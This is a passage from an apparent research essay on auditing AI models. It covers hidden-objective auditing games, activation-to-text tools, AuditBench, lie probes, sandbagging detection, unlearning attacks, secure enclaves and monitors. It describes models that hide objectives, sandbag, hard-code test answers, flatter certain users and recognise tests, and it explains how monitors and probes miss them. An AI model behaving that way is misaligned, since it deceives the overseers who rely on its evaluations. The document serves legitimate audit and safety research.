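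The larger problem is that the winning teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The teams worked through the training data, which is outside-the-box information, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task "crucially relied on training data access". A team with the data and an ordinary API account might have done just as well.

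Later work with AI agents supports this suspicion. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, searching its data and examining its activations. The agent won the auditing game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

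One of the agent's tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. The agent could win when the researchers trained the autoencoder on the same documents as the model, but failed when they trained it on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way to search the training data.

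Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents that could chat with the model and search its pretraining text often searched for a phrase like "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from that data and spent most of their time on it. A process auditor with a full copy of the data and a good search tool might have found the same documents without prompting the model. But a real hidden objective may not be described in any document, and an auditor who reads only the data would then have little to find.

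### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the game with access to the weights but not the training data. They used a natural language autoencoder, a new tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary text.

The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. The first copy receives an activation h (a long list of numbers) and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. If its attempt is ĥ, training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

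‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second copy has nothing else to go on, so the first must put useful information about h into words. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text. They then checked whether the descriptions reflected something the model was using. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the new text back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model's activations. About half the time,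 Opus 4.6 rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing game in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for a model's hidden motive without access to the training data. With the paper's tool for examining activations, the agent found the motive in 12–15% of runs. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of examining the activations. Access to internals can therefore be enough to reveal a hidden objective, although about six in seven runs with the tool still failed.

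Some features of the experiment favoured the tool. The researchers applied it to a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the tool's descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but never reward models. An auditor examining Juniper for the first time wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the old rules gave too little. That seems fair, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. The tool helped agents identify the motive more often, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

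The descriptions also contain made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that wasn't in the passage. An auditor can catch this kind of error by rereading the passage, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They recommend treating the descriptions as ideas to confirm by other means.

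One of their own investigations, for example, looked at why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very little evidence that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A black-box auditor could have seen the Russian replies, and a process auditor could in principle have found the faulty examples, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had access to the model's internals.

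The tool can also detect suspicions that don't appear in a model's output. Anthropic found signs of Claude recognising a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

The tool needs a lot of computing power, which will limit how widely auditors can use it. Training it for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

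### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one model may fail on the next. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 target models for *AuditBench*, with four versions for each of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One model quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. A third, given a coding problem it can't solve, writes in the answers the tests expect and presents this as a full solution.

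An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% |
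| The target writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The power to write the start of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Activations adjusted to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to internals. In each, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the results to the agent. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chatting.

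White-box tools helped only with some targets. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were easier to question. On the harder-to-question targets, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Almost nothing worked on the hardest group of targets, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points.

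Access to internals can still help. On one target that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. But a helper model that wrote the start of the target's replies raised it to 15. For the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. The agent revealed that behaviour by having the target write the user's side of the conversation, where the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

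"Black-box" access here also includes functions that most outsiders don't get. Users of an ordinary chat app can't write the start of the model's reply or make the model speak as the user. An auditor limited to API access should therefore ask for these functions, which appear to be very useful and don't expose the weights.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools in AuditBench produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe several causes.

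In two-thirds of the runs in which the agent could give the target raw text to continue, it never did. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Adjusting a target's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so these agents looked for problems such as self-preservation and missed one target's excessive concern for animal welfare.

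Coming up with the right suspicion is much harder than confirming it, and even with the right evidence, the agent could fail to work out what it meant. On the model that cheated at coding problems, the sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable investigator would probably close some of this gap. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it, and each run ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens. The tools also did not include natural language autoencoders, fine-tuning or the target's training data, so AuditBench tests only part of what a white-box auditor could do. But human auditors also overlook tools, follow false leads and misread evidence, so the gap is unlikely to be limited to AI agents.

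### Fairness, swapped answers and lies

The value of access to internals also depends on the question the auditor wants to answer. For three auditing tasks, Goyal and colleagues jointly varied how much of a model auditors could see, how many queries auditors could make, and how large a probe they could train. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations or, sometimes in this study, only on its outputs.

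In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to test this. More queries reduced the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes, while access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the quantity is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring tool favours men should probably negotiate for more queries.

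In the second task, the auditor sends inputs to a dishonest developer, who sometimes secretly returns the model's answer to a different input. The auditor has to say which answers are genuine. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probes stayed at about 0.5 no matter how many queries they had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction and then the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69.

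The swapped answers were plausible on their own, so the auditor needed other evidence that they didn't match the question. But the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the result might not carry over to a language model. The result also depends on the developer supplying real activations along with the false answer. A developer who could fake the activations convincingly would be harder to catch.

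The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Here a probe works roughly as follows. For each reply, the auditor averages the activations at some layer into a list of numbers, h. The simplest kind of probe calculates a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a single number, both chosen so that lies in the training examples score high and honest replies score low. Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks instead, but the idea is the same.

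Access to one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised the average AUROC by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the average, although one of the four models, Mistral, did gain from deeper layers. More data could not fully make up for the missing layer. The auditor reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, but 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the layer. So for this task, most of the benefit came from a modest kind of grey-box access.

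With all the data and all the layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on lies like those in their training examples, but 0.67 on new kinds of lies. If the scores for lies and for honest replies form two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 83% of lies, while one with 0.67 would catch about 4%.

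The lies used to train the probes came from models instructed to deceive, so a probe could score well by detecting traces of the instruction instead of the lie. In one of the new kinds of lie, the model changed its usual answer after a user said they meant harm. The probes did no better than chance on these lies for two of the models tested. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, presumably because they fit the old kind too closely.

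An auditor who uses a lie probe on Juniper would not know in advance what kind of lies Juniper tells, if it tells any. The figure of 0.67 is therefore the better guide to how well the probe would work. Before relying on the probe, the auditor should test it on several kinds of lie that were not in its training examples.

### Looking for sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute tested probes and other methods against sandbagging models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test, although the red team could show that they could do better. The other three were benign, but two of those had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-argument. A blue team of the same size had to decide which models were sandbagging.

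In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and accusing all three benign models. It wrote that the sandbagger it had missed was the only model fit for release.

Most of the misleading evidence came from the black-box methods. The team tried a range of prompts to see whether any would improve performance, expecting the sandbaggers to improve most. But benign models improved too, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. An AI agent that read the transcripts found one benign model's score of 49.9% on a science test suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

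Another false alarm shows how much the auditors' expectations mattered. One benign model was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be harmless. The red team had padded it with layers that did nothing, so it looked bigger. The blue team expected a bigger model to do better, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. (The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a win.)

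Across many tests, the probes gave clearly raised scores to the sandbagging model that the team missed. But they also responded to double negatives, which had nothing to do with deception. The team couldn't find a reliable way to correct for this, so it didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It took one correct worked answer from a stronger model, repeatedly trained the suspected model on it, and then retested that model. This fully restored the performance of the sandbagging model the team had missed. The team now classified two models in five correctly, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. It ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking tasks where the other sandbagging model underperformed. When the researchers did so after the game, that model's score rose by about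 35 percentage points.

Further training removed sandbagging every time, but it was a weaker way of detecting it because benign models sometimes improved too. One benign model gained 10 points on the science test, and the team continued to suspect it. If 5% of models sandbagged, and a test flagged all of them along with a third of the benign ones, only about 14% of the flagged models would be sandbagging, so an auditor who accused a company on that basis would usually be wrong.

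An auditor who only wants to know how good Juniper is at hacking can fine-tune it on an example and record the higher score without finding out why the first score was lower. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that finding a sandbagger matters in itself, because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways.

The method has other limits. The auditor has to train on the task being tested, since training on a different task did not expose the model that underperformed only at hacking. It may be hard to write a perfect example for messy, open-ended work. The red team had trained its models directly to underperform, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its reasoning or resist the retraining.

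The game supports giving auditors deeper access, but it involved only one blue team and five models. In an earlier trial game with five simpler models, the team made no false accusations. In the second phase, the team had more time as well as more access, so either could explain the extra correct answer. The strongest finding is that a single example was enough to restore full performance in both sandbaggers, using a technique unavailable to a black-box auditor.

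### Fine-tuning as a test for latent capability

Latent capability is a more ordinary problem than sandbagging. A company may try to remove dangerous knowledge from Juniper, find that the model no longer answers questions on the subject, and conclude in good faith that the knowledge is gone when it is still there.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such removal works. They used eight "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and saved versions at several stages. Including one model from other researchers, they had 65 models to test. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of attack that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations.

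The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for the original model and four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
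| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A black-box auditor testing the Representation Rerouting model would have seen a score barely above guessing, and the best prompt attack would have added only two points. After an attack on its weights or activations, the model scored 66%, almost as high as the original model. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood the attacks well, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty producing fluent text.

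The fine-tuning seems to have uncovered biology the models already knew, although some of the training material was biology papers and could have taught them the subject. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, and one step seems far too little to teach a subject from scratch. An auditor can check by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge. If that model improves just as much, the improvement comes from what the training taught.

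Fine-tuning can teach a model new things as well as restore abilities it was hiding, as happened in the sandbagging game. After training on one won game of noughts and crosses, most of the models played almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence. The sandbagger that gained about 35 points at hacking may also have learned something new, since the red team's own method of restoring its ability had raised its score by only 13. A score after fine-tuning therefore estimates what someone could get out of the model with a little effort, which may be more than it was hiding.

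An estimate that errs on the high side is often useful for safety. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also compared it with a private attack from the AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen, and it matched or beat that attack on 60 of 65. A black-box auditor can only say that they found no prompt that worked. If Juniper still can't help with a weapon after competent fine-tuning, an auditor who can fine-tune it has some reason to think that a cleverer prompt would also fail.

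How much a high score matters depends on who else could fine-tune the model. Anyone can do so if the weights are public, and so can anyone who steals private weights. If Juniper's weights are secure and the company doesn't let customers fine-tune it, the score overstates the danger from ordinary users.

All of this evidence comes from versions of one small model, and the main test measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out long tasks such as a hacking campaign. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning attacks and defences into a common toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat such tests on other models and compare the results. For now, fine-tuning has a better record in these experiments than any method of reading a model's internals, so auditors worried about latent capability should ask for it before other forms of white-box access.

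### From access to detection

A white-box audit can find a hidden fault only if the fault leaves a trace in what the auditor examines, a tool reveals the trace, and the auditor recognises and trusts it. These experiments included failures at every stage. The natural language autoencoder showed nothing about reward models at the later layer. The agent in AuditBench saw the feature for programming contests but didn't understand it. The blue team's probes pointed to the right model, but the team set the results aside. If each stage works 70% of the time, the audit will find the fault only about a third of the time.

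Some faults, like the white-box undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, may leave no trace that an auditor could find.

Auditors of a real model, unlike the blue team, may never find out whether they missed something. "White-box access" describes only what the company allowed, so their report should at least state which tools they used, how long they had and what those tools have detected before.

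With white-box access, someone could test how good an audit is by planting known faults in copies of Juniper, mixing them with untouched copies, and counting how many the auditors catch and how many false alarms they raise. Anthropic did something similar in January 2026 to test the methods it uses before releasing its own models. A human working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of the two benign ones.

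That result is much better than the blue team's, but these saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage. Three out of three is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and even ten out of ten would only show that the rate is probably above 74%. Planted faults may also be atypical. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a fault that developed over months of ordinary training could be harder to find.

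## Deep access without handing over the model

To fine-tune Juniper or train a probe on it, an auditor has to use its weights but does not need a copy of them. Several techniques allow this kind of access, and some also hide the auditor's tests from the company.

### Two sets of secrets

Theft of the weights would probably be the worst outcome for the company, because a thief could run Juniper without its filters and train it further. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven security risks of outside evaluation, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that stays open after the audit ends. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Most of their examples do not involve auditors. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model,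 whose full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta sent them to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The leak is therefore a better argument against handing over weights than against controlled access.

However, a company can also lose its weights without handing over the file. Suppose one layer of Juniper multiplies a list of d numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to give y = Wx. An auditor who records x and y for d sufficiently different inputs can arrange them as the columns of two tables, X and Y. Then Y = WX, and the auditor can calculate

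W = YX⁻¹

Real layers include other steps, but Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights without much difficulty. Output probabilities also reveal information about the architecture. A model calculates its many thousands of logits from a much shorter list of activations, so the logits can vary in only as many independent ways as that list has numbers. Someone who collects enough logits can work out the list's length, which companies often keep secret.

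Charnock and colleagues describe further risks. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model or carry know-how from one company to another, and supervising the access takes up staff time. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may spread more know-how than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. They also suspect that companies refuse partly because a deep audit could expose weak performance or careless risk management.

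Auditors need to keep their test prompts secret, but when they test a model through its developer's API, the developer can read those prompts. If the prompts end up in training data, the next model may score well on the test without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data for about half of 31 models. A developer can promise in a contract not to keep the prompts, but an engineer could still save them by mistake. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), high-stakes evaluations therefore used to require exposing either the prompts to the developer or the weights to the evaluator.

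### Structured access

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it private. Users work with the model under technical and often bureaucratic limits that prevent harmful use, and they must not be able to escape those limits by modifying or copying the model. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents this as an attempt to get the best of both approaches, because outsiders can study the model but cannot download it.

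An ordinary API is a shallow form of structured access. In the deepest form, de facto white-box access, the company's server runs the auditor's procedures on the real weights and returns the results. The risk to the company depends mostly on what the server has to send back.

| What the auditor wants to do | What the auditor sends | What has to come back | Risk of revealing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
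| Fine-tune the model | Training examples | Replies from the tuned model | Low |
| Search for harmful prompts with gradients | A starting prompt and a target answer | The prompts that worked | Low |
| Use a lie probe | Labelled transcripts | One score per transcript | Low |
| Explore the model's internal workings | Programs that read or change activations | Often a large volume of raw activations | High |

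Fine-tuning has performed best of the white-box methods in experiments so far, and it is one of the easiest to offer without handing over the model. A company therefore has a weaker security case for refusing fine-tuning than for refusing to release raw activations.

Some of these techniques already work through an interface. By 2023 OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, lets researchers read and change the activations of large models on its servers. This has shown that studying a model's internals remotely is practical, but the service hosts models whose weights are public, so it hasn't shown that doing so is secure.

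Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers and reviewed published studies to find out what a dedicated research interface should provide. They recommended output probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning, continued access to old versions, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. They left out reading and changing a model's internals, because the internals were too sensitive and the methods that used them were immature. The methods have improved since 2023, but the internals are still as sensitive. The researchers they interviewed disagreed about whether an interface could protect the internals while letting researchers study them. One thought it could show which parts of a model mattered for an answer without revealing the actual numbers, while another thought that even this would reveal much of the architecture.

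Auditors also need to develop their tests before they run them. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which the company supplies a mock model that the auditor can examine freely. The auditor writes and debugs a test on the mock, then submits it to run on the real model. Casper and colleagues also want a way to settle disputes when a developer objects to a request. Without one, Juniper's company could cite security to refuse any test that looked likely to embarrass it.

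Structured access benefits the company much more than the auditor. The company's server runs every test, so the company can read the auditor's prompts. The auditor also has to trust that the server ran the test on Juniper and returned the true result.

### An enclave audit, step by step

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It relies on a secret key, which its chip derives from numbers built in at the factory and uses to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The enclave also relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

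Designs differ in detail, but an audit of Juniper might go like this.

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will put the auditor's 400 prompts to Juniper, grade the replies and output a score. Both read the source code and work out what its hash should be.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave, usually on a rented machine. As each piece of software loads, the machine records its hash. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can unlock it.
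3. The company uploads Juniper's weights and the auditor uploads the prompts. Both sets of files are encrypted, so the enclave can't read them yet.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the enclave's public key. This is the attestation. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expected. The report must also include a random number that the party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
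5. If everything matches, each party locks the key to its own files with the enclave's public key and sends it. The enclave can now decrypt the weights and the prompts, but neither party can see the other's.
6. The program runs the test. The enclave releases the score, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the prompts and the code. It then shuts down and destroys the key that protected its memory.

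Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat these protections. This assumes that the hardware works as intended and the agreed software has no serious flaws. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken several enclave designs. Manufacturers have issued updates for some attacks but say others fall outside what the hardware is meant to resist. An auditor should therefore prefer a machine in a neutral data centre to one in the developer's own building.

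Step 1 is difficult if the code is secret. Juniper's company may not want to reveal how it runs the model, and the auditor may not want to reveal how the grading works. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. This should stop hidden code from sending the prompts to the company, but a dishonest company could still produce misleading results by building a different model out of the permitted operations.

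The parties also have to choose what leaves the enclave. If the output included millions of raw activations, the auditor could try to reconstruct the weights, just as they could through an ordinary interface. But the company can't check the result if it sees only a score. Suppose the auditor reports that Juniper gave dangerous answers to 30 prompts, and the company suspects that the grader misread harmless ones. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but that is hard to provide when the prompts are secret. A third party whom both sides trust could perhaps read the disputed replies.

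### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested such an audit with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's tests.

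The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent most of the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation. Some of them wanted a simple signal that the enclave was secure, like the padlock browsers show for an encrypted website.

The model and the data were public, so the pilot tested the procedure without risking anyone's secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the main milestone, two organisations relying on an enclave to protect confidential assets, was still to come.

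Google's August 2026 pilot with AVERI reached that milestone. The model's weights are private. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used the same method to test the model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

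The pilot was still some way from a full audit. Trask and colleagues explain that AVERI could not inspect all the code because replacing Google's private components with open-source ones would have been too much work. Part of the operating system was open source, but outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy and confirm the hash because the build used private signing keys. Google also both ran the cloud and verified the attestation.

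"Frontier-class" is also a generous label for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025 that fitted on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Enclaves would then have to span many chips and encrypt the traffic between them. The timing of that traffic could still leak information about the model, a problem the 2024 team listed for future research.

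Trask and colleagues examine whether two organisations could keep their secrets from each other, and do not report test scores. They conclude that the main obstacle is now the work of agreeing on contracts and reviewing code. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software in its research on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

### Attestable Audits and the cost of an enclave

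An enclave can also produce a result that people outside the audit can check. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that publishes each signed result in a public log. They built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time could use a computer's main processor but not a graphics chip. To fit Llama 3.1 8B into the available memory, they compressed its weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

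| | Compressed model in an enclave | Uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Rate of toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. Most of the increase came from doing without the graphics chip. Running the compressed model on an ordinary processor without the enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times as much as on the graphics chip, and the enclave roughly doubled that.

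This speed is practical for a short test, since generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. But some of the AI Security Institute's hacking simulations allow 100 million tokens per attempt, and one attempt could take more than a year and a half. Enclaves on graphics chips should add much less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to fall to as little as fivefold, while Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5%. NVIDIA makes the chips, so an independent measurement on a large model would be welcome.

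### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Juniper's company would first publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights without disclosing them. It would then run the test, and software would translate the run into a vast set of arithmetic equations and use them to produce a proof that weights matching the commitment give the stated score. An auditor could check this proof without trusting a chipmaker or a cloud provider.

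South and colleagues (2024) used this method to prove how well models with secret weights scored on public test data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) also proved that a model's weights came from training on a committed dataset, and could then answer questions about the data without releasing it. They did this for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than frontier models.

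The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token, and the proof has to account for all of them. Schnabl and colleagues say their method is orders of magnitude faster than the one South and colleagues used. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can use them reliably at scale.

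Zero-knowledge proofs also protect the company more than the auditor. The company has to run the test to produce the proof, so it sees the prompts. An auditor who wants to keep them secret would still need an enclave or some other protection.

### From the tested file to the product

Attestation shows that particular code ran on a particular file, but not that the file is the model customers use, so a company could still substitute a different model.

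Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running the product in an enclave as well. Before it accepts any prompts, this second enclave downloads the audit's signed statement, hashes the model it received, and stops if the hash does not match the one in the statement. Each reply comes with a signature that ties it to the audited model and its score. A customer who received a dangerous answer could use the signature to show a regulator that an audited model had produced it.

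Commercial services have begun to offer part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its system prompt are approved. Including the system prompt is useful because a company can change a model's behaviour considerably without changing the weights.

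Any change to a model changes its hash, so after even a trivial update to Juniper, the company would have to repeat the audit or explain the difference. Schnabl and colleagues allow for compression by having an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. This proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. In their experiment, the compressed model was 7.5 percentage points less accurate, although a shorter limit on its input may explain part of that.

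The enclave also doesn't stop Juniper from recognising a test, because Juniper still receives the prompts that are hidden from the company. Secrecy can prevent the company from training Juniper on those exact prompts, which removes one way a model could learn to recognise them. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would also shut down a model that tampered with its test environment, because the hash would no longer match. But the enclave they describe calculates hashes as software loads, so it would need further checks to detect later changes.

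### Which failures these tools help with

An interface lets an auditor use a method that would otherwise require the weights, and an enclave or a proof makes the result harder to fake, but none of these tools can find a fault by itself.

| Failure class | Research interface | Enclave or zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or botched steps | Little help | Can show that a particular test ran in full |
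| False or selective reporting | Lets the auditor repeat a reported test | Exposes a false score for a signed run, but not runs the company kept private |
| Openly shown danger | Ordinary tests | The same tests, with a result outsiders can check |
| Latent capability | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning in an enclave, if the agreed code includes it; too costly to prove for a large model |
| Rare or triggered behaviour | Searches that use gradients | No better than the test that runs inside |
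| Test-dependent behaviour | Experiments that change activations | An enclave can keep tests out of training data, but the model can still recognise them |
| Failures of surrounding controls | Tests of any filters the interface includes | Covers only the filters loaded with the model |

The clearest benefit is protection against false reporting, which could help process-only auditors too. Suppose Juniper's company had run its own hacking tests in an enclave, using code that also reported how many tasks were complete. When the run crashed, the enclave would have produced either no signed score or one marked as covering 230 of 400 tasks. An auditor could have learned this from the signed record without prompting Juniper.

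A company could still run a test many times and show the auditor only the best result. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes its first attestation before it loads the model or the test. If the public log kept these first attestations, an auditor could see that a run had started but no result had followed. The attestation would not name the model, so the auditor would have to ask the company which model it was and why the result was missing.

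## Auditors working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, auditors work inside the company. At Juniper's company, an embedded auditor could ask the engineer who started an unexplained test run what happened, then check the answer against the server log. This is the strongest form of process-only audit, as long as the auditors run no tests on the model. Most embedded auditors also want to run tests, and doing so would make the audit more than process-only.

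### Checking controls where they run

Suppose Juniper's company uses copies of Juniper as agents that write code and run experiments. A second AI system, the monitor, reviews what the agents do and raises an alarm when something looks dangerous. The company states in its safety report that the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions.

That figure could be correct even if the control as a whole works badly. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators check how much of the agents' activity the monitor covers, how reliably it recognises harm, and whether staff review its alarms soon enough to prevent damage. If the monitor covers 60% of the activity, flags 90% of the harmful actions in it, and staff review 80% of the alarms in time, the company stops only about 43% of harmful actions.

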